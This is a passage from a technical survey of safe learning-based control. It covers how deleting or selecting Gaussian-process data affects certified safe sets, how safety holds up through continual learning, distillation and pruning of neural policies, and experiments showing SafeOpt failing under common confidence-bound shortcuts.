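If every trial has to use one of the available actions and none of them is safe, no improvement to the test can avoid this. An engineer can run such a test when each violation is minor and reversible, or when she can measure the limits some other way. For example, a laboratory can test a compound for toxicity before any patient takes it, and engineers can let a rover's wheels slip on a slope in a test yard on Earth. If the first violation of a limit would destroy the machine, she has to rely on a computed proof or on data from inside the safe set, and accept that some infeasible goals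 will stay undecided.

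## Discarding data from a learned model

Most of the methods above keep every measurement, and each new measurement makes a Gaussian process (GP) slower. Fitting a GP exactly to n points takes on the order of n³ operations because the computer has to invert an n × n matrix, so doubling the data makes fitting take about 8 times as long. After that, each new estimate takes about n operations and each standard deviation about n².

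In *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2023) ran into this limit with a cart-pole, a motorised cart that has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. Their controller had to choose a new motor voltage every 25 milliseconds. With 6,957 data points, each choice took 60.4 milliseconds on average, and the delay kept the cart from swinging the pole up properly.

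Engineers can save some computing time without discarding data. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, update the existing factorisation of the matrix when a point is added or removed, instead of recomputing it. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, speed up SafeOpt's search for its next decision. But the matrix keeps growing, so a system that learns for long enough has to leave some data out.

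### What deletion does to the certified set

If the kernel and its settings stay fixed, removing a data point never lowers the GP's variance anywhere. The variance is the smallest expected squared error that any weighted sum of the readings can achieve, and with fewer readings there are fewer sums to choose from. Deleting data therefore widens the uncertainty ranges, which usually shrinks the certified set.

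It doesn't always do so, because deletion also moves the mean. Suppose a rover has measured a safety margin of 1 at one spot and −0.1 at another, and the correlation between the spots is 0.95. As in the earlier examples, the prior variance is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and √β = 2. With both readings, the range at the second spot is −0.20 to 0.18, so the rover stays away. If it deletes the second reading, the range becomes 0.29 to 1.59, and the rover certifies a spot it had measured as unsafe.

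The mistake here is that β is too small. A function that falls from 1 to −0.1 between such closely correlated spots has an RKHS norm of at least 3.5, so the theorem requires √β to be above 3.5. With √β = 3.5, the lower end of the range after deletion is −0.20, and the rover still stays away. A β that is too small may do no harm while the rover has plenty of data nearby, but then cause an accident once the rover has deleted that data.

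Extra caution can also cause problems. In the one-dimensional example, the rover took its last reading at x = 1.575. If it discards all earlier readings, it can certify only the ground from 1.4625 to 1.6875. It then has no certified route home, although it could return slowly by taking a new reading every few centimetres. SafeOpt avoids this by storing the ranges and never letting them widen, which works as long as the ground doesn't change.

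### Choosing data by their noisy values

The bound on the GP's error holds even when the system chooses each location based on earlier readings, because the proof only requires the noise in a reading to be unpredictable when the system decides to take it. The system can also choose whether to keep a reading, as long as it decides before seeing it.

Suppose the true margin at a spot is −0.05, and a rover measures it 100 times but keeps only the ten highest readings. Their average is about 0.12. The GP treats them as ten ordinary readings and gives a standard deviation of about 0.03. The lower end of the range, two standard deviations below the average, is then about 0.06, so the rover certifies unsafe ground as safe.

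Fan and Li (2019) use a milder version of that rule in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*. They use a GP to model how a learned estimate of future safety costs changes from one step to the next. They keep a reading only if it is close to the size of the immediate safety cost and not too close to zero. They then apply the standard confidence bound, assuming that the noise is no larger than the tolerance they used to filter the readings. But the filter makes the remaining errors look small even if the original errors were large.

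Rules that look only at locations are safer, but they can still go wrong if the system chooses after the fact, because it may have picked those locations in response to earlier noise. There are two ways round the problem:

- If the noise has a hard limit, each reading excludes some functions with certainty. The system can then delete any readings it likes, for any reason, and the remaining ones will never exclude the truth. This applies to the rover with a Lipschitz constant and a fixed error allowance.
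- If the noise has no hard limit, the engineer can widen the ranges until they hold for every possible selection at once. This means dividing δ by the number of selections, which adds the logarithm of that number inside the square root in the formula for √β.

There are about 10¹⁰⁶ ways to choose 40 points out of 6,957, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 243. With the values used earlier for the other terms, √β rises from 2.2 to about 7.4, so the ranges become more than three times as wide.

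### Keeping the points that the model predicted badly

Maiworm and colleagues let the data set change as the system moves. Their controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It updates its data as follows:

1. Predict the next output and calculate the variance of the prediction.
2. When the reading arrives, consider adding it if the prediction error or the variance exceeds a threshold.
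3. If the data set is full, drop the oldest point to make room.
4. Recalculate the cost of the best plan with the new data set, and adopt the new set only if the cost doesn't rise.

They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor. The controller set a coolant temperature every half minute to bring a concentration from 0.6 to 0.439 moles per litre, within limits of 0.35 and 0.65. It started with 40 data points from around the target and never held more than that. It reacted slightly more slowly than a version that could keep every point, but settled at almost the same time.

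Step 4 mattered more than the size of the data set. Without it, some runs hadn't reached the target by the end of the simulation. Maiworm and colleagues had added outliers to the readings, but the same failures occurred without them, so ordinary noise was enough to spoil the model. With step 4, all the runs were very similar, although the rule also rejected some useful readings.

Step 2 selects points by their noisy values, so a confidence bound on this GP would be doubtful. The safety theorem instead assumes that the prediction error always stays below some sufficiently small number. Under that assumption, the system respects its limits and stays near the target if it starts in a suitable region. Engineers generally can't compute that region, so they have to estimate it by simulation. For the reactor, the region shrank as the prediction errors grew.

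Dropping the oldest point also makes the controller forget places it has left, so it has to learn them again when it returns. Maiworm and colleagues suggest using separate GPs for different regions.

### Measuring only when the safety condition needs it

A system can also keep its data set small by taking fewer measurements. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems in which the effect of the control input is partly unknown. It uses a control barrier function, which is nonnegative on the safe set and negative elsewhere. A safety filter changes the proposed input whenever the function's value could otherwise fall too fast, and the permitted rate of fall drops to zero at the edge of the safe set.

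The filter needs to know what the control input does. Suppose a car's model estimates that one unit of braking slows it by 2, give or take 1.5. Braking is then certain to help, and enough of it will keep the car safe. If the estimate is 1, give or take 1.5, the model can't rule out that braking speeds the car up, so no amount is certain to work. Lederer and colleagues therefore require

(estimated effect of the input) / (√β × its standard deviation) > 1.

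The system takes a measurement when this ratio gets close to 1. A reading taken with no input leaves the estimate of the input's effect unchanged, so at each trigger a second filter makes the input large enough to be informative, in a safe direction. Lederer and colleagues prove that a minimum time always passes between triggers, and they trigger slightly early to allow for the delay before a digital controller can respond. They tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control system.

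This rule avoids the selection problem because the system decides whether to measure before it sees the noise. However, a trigger only slows the growth of the data set, so a car that keeps meeting new conditions will eventually collect too many points.

### Choosing new points for every decision

Choi and colleagues keep all their data in storage but use only a few points for each decision. Their safety filter looks for the input closest to the one proposed, subject to a safety condition that must hold at the pessimistic end of the GP's range. They prove that if the uncertainty is small enough in one particular direction, the one in which the input is expected to improve safety fastest, then some input satisfies the condition, provided the motors are strong enough. The points worth using are those that reduce uncertainty in that direction:

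1. Before the run, calculate the correlation between every pair of points, and mark the pairs whose correlation is at least ε.
2. At each control step, estimate the direction in which the input improves safety fastest.
3. Score every point by how informative it is about that direction in the current state.
4. Select the point with the highest score, and rule out every point marked as correlated with it.
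5. Repeat step 4 until there are M points.
6. Fit the GP to these points and run the safety filter.

Ruling out correlated points is essential. In a small test problem, a version without this step picked its points from a single cluster near the current state. Increasing the number of points from 5 to 20 barely reduced the uncertainty, and the filter found no input that met the safety condition. With ε = 0.95, the full method took at most one point from each cluster and found an input that met the condition with 10 points.

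The theorem behind the method is much weaker than this result. It guarantees that the selected points reduce the uncertainty by at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε(M − 2)) of their total score, which is about 0.3% for ε = 0.95 and M = 20.

Choi and colleagues then tried the method on two larger systems, a simulated two-legged robot with twice the mass its designers had assumed and the physical cart-pole, whose cart had to stay within 35 centimetres of the centre of its track.

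| | Simulated walker | Physical cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Points stored | 12,765 | 6,957 |
| Points used per decision | 30 | 40 |
| Average time with all points | 238.3 ms | 60.4 ms |
| Average time with selected points | 22.9 ms | 11.8 ms |
| Result with selected points | Walked 15 steps without falling | Stayed within the limit in 10 of 10 runs, balanced the pole in 6 |

Selecting points takes on the order of NM + M³ operations for N stored points, compared with N² for using them all. For the cart-pole, that is about 140 times fewer operations, but the controller was only 5 times faster because some of its work, such as solving for the input, doesn't depend on the data. The walker's average time per decision is also close to its 25-millisecond deadline, with a standard deviation of 4.4 milliseconds. If the times were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the decisions would be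 late. A simulator can pause until a late decision is ready, but a real robot could fall in the meantime.

A filter based on the manufacturer's model alone let the cart-pole break its limit in several trials, so the learned model helped keep the cart within its limit. The cart stayed within its limit even in the four runs that failed to balance the pole. The filter makes the cart drop the pole when the cart gets too close to the end of the track. Ten runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about 26%.

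Choi and colleagues assume a valid β, which they chose in the experiments by checking the ranges against the training data. Their formal guarantee has a gap because they state the bound for the full data set but apply it to the selected points, and the selection depends on the noise, since step 2 estimates the best direction from noisy readings. Widening the ranges to cover every possible selection would close this gap, but the filter might then fail to find a safe input more often. When that happens, their controller uses the input that comes closest to meeting the condition, and the guarantee no longer holds.

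### When the system itself changes

So far, deleting data has removed information and usually made the system more cautious. But deleting old readings helps if tyres wear down or a payload shifts, because those readings no longer describe the system. The GP treats every reading as evidence about one fixed function, so a large stock of old data makes its predictions wrong while keeping its uncertainty estimates small.

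Suppose a rover has taken 100 readings of about 1 at some spot, and the ground then softens until the true margin is −0.2. After one new reading, the model's range for the margin, with √β = 2, is 0.97 to 1.01. The rover needs nearly 480 new readings before it stops certifying the spot as safe. If it keeps only the latest 20 readings, it needs 16. If it discards all the old readings once a new one contradicts them, it needs one.

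Several of the rules above handle such a change badly. A trigger based on variance alone will never fire in a place with plenty of old data, whatever the new readings are. The scores of Choi and colleagues ignore a point's age. The error test of Maiworm and colleagues would catch the change at once, but their cost test might then reject the new reading. If a reactor's catalyst weakens and the target becomes harder to reach, accurate data raise the cost of the best plan, which is the test's criterion for rejecting data. SafeOpt's rule that ranges never widen would preserve the old certificate forever, so it must also be dropped.

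Discarding all the data after one surprising reading can throw away valid data, because the reading may be an outlier. With a valid β, a false alarm only shrinks the certified set, and the system can measure again if it still has a safe state to stay in. But missing a real change can destroy the machine. A sensible design therefore keeps a small safe set that doesn't depend on the disputed data.

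When engineers know how fast the system can change, they can let readings expire gradually. Suppose the margin in the one-dimensional example can drift by up to 0.02 a day. The rover then adds 0.02 to its error allowance of 0.1 for each day of a reading's age. Its reading of 0.2125 at x = 1.575 stops certifying even the spot where it was taken after about five and a half days, while the reading of 1 at the start lasts 45 days.

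## Merging and pruning neural policies

A neural network stores what it has learned in a fixed set of numbers called weights, so the time it takes to make a decision does not grow with the amount of training data. A Gaussian process, by contrast, slows down because its matrix grows with the data. But a single weight can affect a neural network's behaviour in many states, so a change that improves one behaviour can damage another. Engineers who add a skill, combine several policies or shrink a network must therefore check whether the result is still safe.

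### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old behaviour when a network learns something new. Suppose that at the edge of a crater, a rover's network scores braking at 2w and accelerating at 1, where w is a weight. With w = 0.8, the rover brakes. Later training on flat ground, where speed earns more reward, lowers w to 0.4. The rover now accelerates at the crater's edge, although the new training included no craters.

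In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) tested whether a safe policy stays safe after further training. They used Frozen Lake, a simulated 4 × 4 grid of ice where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. They trained a safe policy on one map, then trained it further on a map with the holes in different places. Back on the first map, the policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the states where a wrong move could end in a hole. But only 10% of its runs were safe, because a few wrong moves can make most runs unsafe if they lie on the agent's route.

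A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old task. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With F = 1 and λ = 10, lowering the rover's w from 0.8 to 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.8. If the change reduces the error on the new task by more than 0.8, training makes the change anyway. In Frozen Lake, EWC raised the share of safe runs on the first map from 10% to 60%.

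### SafeAdapt keeps the weights inside a certified box

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, replaces the penalty with a hard limit. For the rover, any w above 0.5 makes braking the preferred action. An engineer could therefore certify the range from 0.55 to 1.05 and move w back to 0.55 whenever training tries to lower it further. SafeAdapt does this for every weight at once:

1. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step.
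2. SafeAdapt lists every state with at least one unsafe action, together with the safe actions there. This list is the safe demonstration set.
3. Starting from a safe policy, it looks for the largest box of weights, θᵢ* ± αᵢ, in which every policy chooses a safe action in every listed state.
4. It trains on the new task with any gradient-based method. After each update, it clips every weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

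SafeAdapt checks the infinitely many policies in the box together using interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of weights through the network and calculates ranges that are certain to contain the outputs. These ranges give a lower limit on the total probability that any policy in the box assigns to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(1 + M) guarantees that the most likely action is safe. For example, with three safe actions and one unsafe one, a total above 3/4 means that the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe one has a probability below 1/4.

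The test is stricter than necessary. If the only safe action has a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, a policy that always takes the most likely action is safe, but it fails the test because 0.25 is below 1/2.

#### What the theorem covers

The theorem guarantees that after every update, the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed state of the old task, which the paper calls the source task. It needs four assumptions:

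- The states and actions are finite in number, so that the list can be complete.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy passes the probability test.
- Once deployed, the agent always takes its likeliest action.

If the labels are correct, these assumptions keep the agent safe for a whole run, because every safe action leads to a safe state that has another safe action. They also exclude dead ends, so the engineer has to label any action that leads to one as unsafe.

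The guarantee doesn't cover the new task. The agent can fall into holes on the second map while it learns, so SafeAdapt is not a safe exploration method for that map. The certificate covers only the agent's most likely action, but the agent tries random actions during training. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good performance, since the box may contain no policy that reaches the goal on either map.

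#### Results

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with plain further training, using 10 runs of each. Their second test was Poisoned Apple, a 5 × 5 grid where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. On the old tasks, the original policies earned 1.00 in Frozen Lake and 1.96 in Poisoned Apple.

| | Listed states with a safe choice | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
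|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, plain training | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, plain training | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the certificate made a large practical difference and didn't reduce performance on the new task. In Poisoned Apple, every method's runs were safe, so the certificate only prevented mistakes in states that the agents didn't visit. SafeAdapt also lost more than half of its reward on the old task there, which is consistent with the theorem, because the box guarantees safety but not reward. Frozen Lake is the easier case, since its agent receives a label for the current task and can learn a separate behaviour for each map.

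On larger Frozen Lake maps, up to 8 × 8, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task, but its performance on the new task dropped modestly at the largest size. Bigger networks are harder to handle because the ranges from interval bound propagation get looser with each layer, which makes the box smaller.

The certificate also covers some merging and pruning. The average of two policies in the same box is also in the box, so an engineer can merge them by averaging without a new proof. If a weight's certified range includes zero, as 0.03 ± 0.05 does, the engineer can delete that weight. She can delete all such weights together because the certificate holds for every combination of values in the box. Separately trained policies usually don't share a box, so merging them requires a different method.

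### Adding a penalty for violations

SafeAdapt needs a complete list of states, so it can't be used on most robots. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) tried a simpler approach on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot had to travel as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps it either lost legs or got them back, so it had to learn to crawl without forgetting how to walk. Each of the five runs lasted 8 million steps.

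Their method, Safe EWC, combines EWC with a reward of r − 5C, where r is the ordinary reward and C is the cost of a violation. They compared it with ordinary EWC and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method that limits expected costs but does not protect against forgetting. The table covers the undamaged robots. Forgetting is the percentage drop in reward between the end of one period and the start of the next.

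| | Violation cost per period | Forgetting | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CPO | 787 | 47% | 2,034 |
| HalfCheetah, EWC | 25,044 | 26% | 4,690 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe EWC | 680 | 20% | 2,693 |
| Ant, CPO | 874 | 15% | 2,901 |
| Ant, EWC | 11,543 | −402% | 3,973 |
| Ant, Safe EWC | 323 | −507% | 2,881 |

Ordinary EWC preserved the old skill but did not keep the agent within the speed limit, because breaking the limit didn't reduce the agent's reward. The penalty cut the violation cost on HalfCheetah by 97%, to slightly less than CPO's.

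The Ant results are harder to interpret. The negative figures mean that the robot did better when it came back to a condition than when it left it, but both EWC methods learned slowly for the first four to five million steps, and even a small gain over a low early reward can be a large percentage. A robot that moves slowly also rarely breaks a speed limit. Coursey and colleagues use this to explain one of the best HalfCheetah results, in which the robot without its front leg had a violation cost of 17 under Safe EWC and 630 under CPO.

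Even in the best cases, Safe EWC reduced violations but did not eliminate them. If breaking the limit adds 6 to the reward and has a cost of 1, the agent still gains 1 after the penalty of 5. Coursey and colleagues chose the factor of 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost that ordinary EWC had produced, so an engineer would have to run an unsafe agent first to find the factor. They also told the algorithm when each task changed, whereas a real robot would have to detect its own damage.

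### Distilling several teachers into one student

In policy distillation, a network called the student learns to copy the actions of one or more trained policies, its teachers. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to build a single robot policy from a growing number of specialists. Reinforcement learning trains each specialist separately on its own task. The student then trains on recorded demonstrations by minimising the average squared difference between its actions and the teacher's.

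To limit forgetting, the method keeps a small, varied set of old demonstrations and mixes them with the new ones. The student also contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts handle each input. When all the experts are in heavy use, the method adds more. It then trains in two phases, freezing the old experts in the first and the router in the second, so that learning new skills disrupts the old ones less.

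He and colleagues tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks. After learning ten tasks in sequence, the student succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for separate models. A student trained on each new task without protection succeeded 12.3% of the time, and one trained with EWC succeeded 16.8% of the time.

A harder test had 25 tasks in five groups. The teachers averaged 81.6% success and the student reached 69.4%. The student's success on earlier tasks was slightly higher at the end than when it first learned them. It reached 28.0% without the old demonstrations and 57.2% without the extra experts, so remembering old behaviour depended mainly on the stored data. In a smaller two-stage test, about 10 of the original 120 or so demonstrations were enough to retain the old behaviour.

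These results measure task success rather than safety, and a robot arm that hits the table on its way to opening a drawer may still complete the task. The training objective also gives no extra weight to dangerous moments. A student that copies its teacher perfectly for 999 steps and then fails to brake, an error of 1, has an average squared error of 0.001. Another student that is off by about 0.03 at every step has almost the same average squared error but may never crash. A small selection of demonstrations can also leave out the one in which the teacher avoided a rare danger, while SafeAdapt's list includes every dangerous state by construction.

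### Pruning, and why smaller networks are easier to verify

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Neuron pruning removes whole neurons, the network's computing units, along with their connections. Both reduce the computation needed for each decision, but neuron pruning helps more on ordinary hardware.

Neuron pruning also makes proofs easier. In many networks, each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. This function is a straight line on each side of zero, so if x can be positive or negative, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. A network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 5 × 10³³ for 112 neurons and 134 million for 27. Weight pruning reduces the arithmetic in each case but leaves most of the cases.

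Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They asked three verifiers whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could change the network's answer, and allowed 10 minutes per question. Their smaller network gave these results after the heaviest pruning:

| | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Solved by ERAN | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by Marabou |
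|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Weight pruning | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8 of 19 |
| Neuron pruning | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 19 |

The neuron-pruned network was the easiest to verify, even though it had nearly twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one. But pruning also reduced the share of images on which it withstood a standard attack from 32% to 17%, so verification was more likely to find that the network wasn't robust. Moderate pruning wasn't always enough to make verification practical. When Guidotti and colleagues removed half the neurons from a network twice as large, ERAN solved one question in 20 and the other verifiers solved none.

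On several sparse networks, Marabou stopped immediately and wrongly reported that no harmful change existed. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical errors and counted these cases as failures, but an engineer who trusted the report would have accepted a false proof.

Pruning can also improve what a verifier can prove. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) reported gains of up to 24.5% in certified accuracy on small colour photographs, for networks trained to resist attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier proves that the network gives the right answer despite small changes to the image. Part of the gain comes from tighter bounds. If each input to a neuron can vary by ±0.1 and the weights are 3, −2 and 0.5, interval bound propagation calculates that the weighted sum can vary by ±0.55. Deleting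 the smallest weight reduces that to ±0.50, and the difference accumulates over many neurons and layers.

### Removing only what a proof allows

With ordinary pruning, a proof about either the original or the pruned network doesn't apply to the other. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) avoids this problem by removing a neuron only after proving that it is redundant. For example, if a neuron's input x can never be negative, max(0, x) always equals x, so the next layer can do the same calculation without the neuron.

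Lahav and Katz tested this on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 310 neurons each. Only 4.2% of the neurons were redundant for every possible input. Allowing an error of 0.01 per neuron raised this to 4.9%, but the guaranteed limit on the output error was then 525, which they describe as far from tight.

Many more neurons become redundant when the inputs cover a smaller range. Lahav and Katz divided the input space into 32,768 boxes and gave each box its own copy of the network. In a sample of 50 boxes, they could remove 82.5% of the neurons on average. Removing 70.2% left the outputs unchanged, and removing the other 12.3% could change the scores but not the system's decision. Each decision takes much less computation, but storing all the copies takes much more memory. If the average holds for all the boxes, the full set has over 5,000 times as many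 neurons as the original network. Some proofs were also slow, and each had a time limit of four hours.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, verify a smaller version of the network and leave the deployed one unchanged. For a given range of inputs, their method finds neurons whose outputs are nearly constant and replaces them with an interval containing those outputs. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.98 and 1, and the next neuron multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution is then between 0.96 and 1.02, and the verifier can use that range without calculating either output. The reduced network's output range includes every output the original can produce for those inputs, so if the reduced network is safe, the original is too. If the reduced network fails the check, the original may still be safe, because the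 interval also includes combinations of neuron outputs that never occur.

### VERINTER checks the whole run

The studies from 2020 to 2023 verify what a network outputs for a given range of inputs. A policy's safety also depends on where its actions lead. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, check this with a method called VERINTER, which needs a complete model of the environment with all its transition probabilities:

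1. Begin at the starting state, look up the policy's action and add every state it could lead to. Repeat for each new state until there are none left. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no remaining choices.
2. Use Storm, a program for checking such models, to calculate the exact probability of a safety property, such as avoiding a collision.
3. Prune part of the network, build the chain again and recalculate the probability.
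4. If the pruned policy still meets the requirement, try to prune more. If it doesn't, treat the deleted connections as essential for safety.

VERINTER has no separate step for undoing a change, but the engineer can go back to the last version that passed.

The chain has to be rebuilt because changing one action can make a safe policy unsafe. Suppose a rover crosses two slopes with a 0.4% chance of falling on each, so its total risk is 0.8%, below a limit of 1%. If pruning changes its route over the second slope to one with a 2% risk, the total rises to 2.4% and the policy exceeds the limit.

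Gross and Spieker removed one input from each of five policies by cutting all its connections:

| Environment | Safety measure | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Finishing two jobs | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Crossing the road | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | Not falling | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | Not colliding | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | Not going bankrupt | 1 | 1 |

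The taxi didn't need the passenger's horizontal position to finish its jobs, and the trader didn't need the selling price to avoid bankruptcy. In Avoidance, losing the x-coordinate made an already unsafe policy much worse. The small change in Freeway doubled the risk of failure, from 1% to 2%. The zeros for Crazy Climber are probably the chance of falling rather than of not falling, because the paper also reports that this policy avoids falls.

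In the taxi environment, deleting the smallest weights preserved safety for longer than deleting weights at random. But safety didn't fall steadily. With about 42% of the first layer pruned, the chance of finishing two jobs rose slightly. An engineer who stops at the first failure may therefore miss a smaller network that is safe. A failure also shows only that removing the whole group of connections is unsafe, so some of them may still be unnecessary.

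VERINTER's answer is exact for the model, but the model has to be small enough for a computer to list every state the policy can reach. Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, which has billions of weights and a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Engineers who prune such a model, or quantise it by storing its weights with fewer digits, have to compare its behaviour on test prompts before and after, and finding no failures in those tests doesn't rule out rare failures.

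## Controlled experiments in simulation and on impossible tasks

In a simulation, researchers can choose the true safety function, so they know how complex it is and exactly where the safety limit is. They can break one assumption of a theorem at a time and count the accidents that follow.

### SafeOpt with the usual shortcut

SafeOpt's safety guarantee relies on a formula for √β that adds a noise term to B, the bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no earlier implementation that used this formula. Its confidence intervals were often too wide to allow any exploration, so researchers set √β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

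Two standard deviations would cover about 95% of the probability at a single input if the GP model were right, but SafeOpt needs ranges that hold at every input and in every iteration. For a function with a norm of 10, the theorem requires √β to be at least 10.

To test the shortcut, Fiedler and colleagues drew 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets, each with 100 noisy readings between 0 and 1. With √β = 2, the function left its range at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so the shortcut must have almost always worked for some functions and almost always failed for others. Some failures were to be expected, because far from any reading the range is ±2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach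 10.

A range that misses the true value causes an accident only if SafeOpt acts on it. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. They gave it a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. In the table, "performance" is how far the final recommendation lies above the safety limit, as a share of the largest margin possible. LoSBO is their replacement for SafeOpt.

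| | SafeOpt, √β = 2 | SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | SafeOpt, B = 10 (true) | SafeOpt, B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, all functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never got started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

With the shortcut, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the safety limit. The average over all functions was much lower, but SafeOpt's theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ for every function that meets its assumptions, so the guarantee should be judged by the worst function. In the column for B = 2.5, the average was 0.86%, below the δ of 1% that Fiedler and colleagues had set, and an engineer who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held.

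With the true norm, SafeOpt never broke the limit, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring. This happened because the noise setting left a standard deviation of about 0.1 at an input that SafeOpt had just measured. With √β above 10, the range there was at least ±1, so a safe seed had to lie about 1 above the limit before SafeOpt could certify any of its neighbours. Doubling B kept more than two thirds of the runs from starting, so an engineer who doesn't know the norm can't just choose a very large B.

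The kernel can be wrong too. When Fiedler and colleagues used a kernel with a length scale four times too long, which makes the function look smoother than it is, 12.57% of all runs broke the limit. (They also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function. One of the two figures must be wrong, because the worst function can't do better than the average.)

### Why readings cannot bound the norm

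The obvious remedy is to estimate the norm from the readings. Suppose the readings are exact. Of all the functions that pass through them, one has the smallest norm. Call it s. Any other function f that passes through the same readings satisfies

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

We can calculate ‖s‖ from the readings, but they contain no information about the size of f − s, which is zero at every measured input. The readings therefore give a lower bound on the norm of f but no upper bound.

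For example, suppose the only reading is 1 and the kernel has k(x, x) = 1. The smallest possible norm is then 1. A function that matches this reading but drops to −5 at an uncorrelated input has a norm of at least √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. If it drops to −50, the norm is at least 50.

Safe exploration makes this worse, because all the samples come from the safe region and the function may change most sharply outside it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that follows x(t+1) = ax(t), with a reward based on its distance from equilibrium. With a = 0.9999 the system converges to equilibrium, and with a = 1.0001 it diverges exponentially. An algorithm that stays on the stable side never samples the steepest part of the function.

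An upper estimate needs an additional assumption about the function. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, assume that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. For Matérn-type kernels, they prove that ‖f − s‖ then shrinks at least as fast as a power of the spacing between readings. Their method calculates ‖s‖² on finer and finer grids and extrapolates to a spacing of zero. If halving the spacing twice raises ‖s‖² from 15 to 17.5 and then to 18.75, the second increase is half the first, so extrapolation gives a limit of 20 and an estimated norm of √20, or about 4.5.

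The estimates were very accurate on test functions with known norms. With one of the kernels, the true norm of sin(2πx) was 21.19, the estimate was also 21.19 and the estimated upper bound was 21.29. Wenzel and colleagues write that their upper bound always held, but in one of their results it was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. An error this small would hardly matter in practice, but it shows that an extrapolation from finitely many points is still an estimate. They acknowledge this and compare the extrapolation to using the normal approximation in statistics.

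SafeOpt can't use this method, because the method needs exact readings on a dense grid over the whole domain, including the unsafe parts. It used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. It suits cases where each reading is a computation. Wenzel and colleagues wanted to replace a chemical reactor controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, with a faster approximation. They used the estimated norm to bound the approximation error, and the bound held at every point they checked on a grid of 10,000.

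### LoSBO relies on a slope and a noise limit

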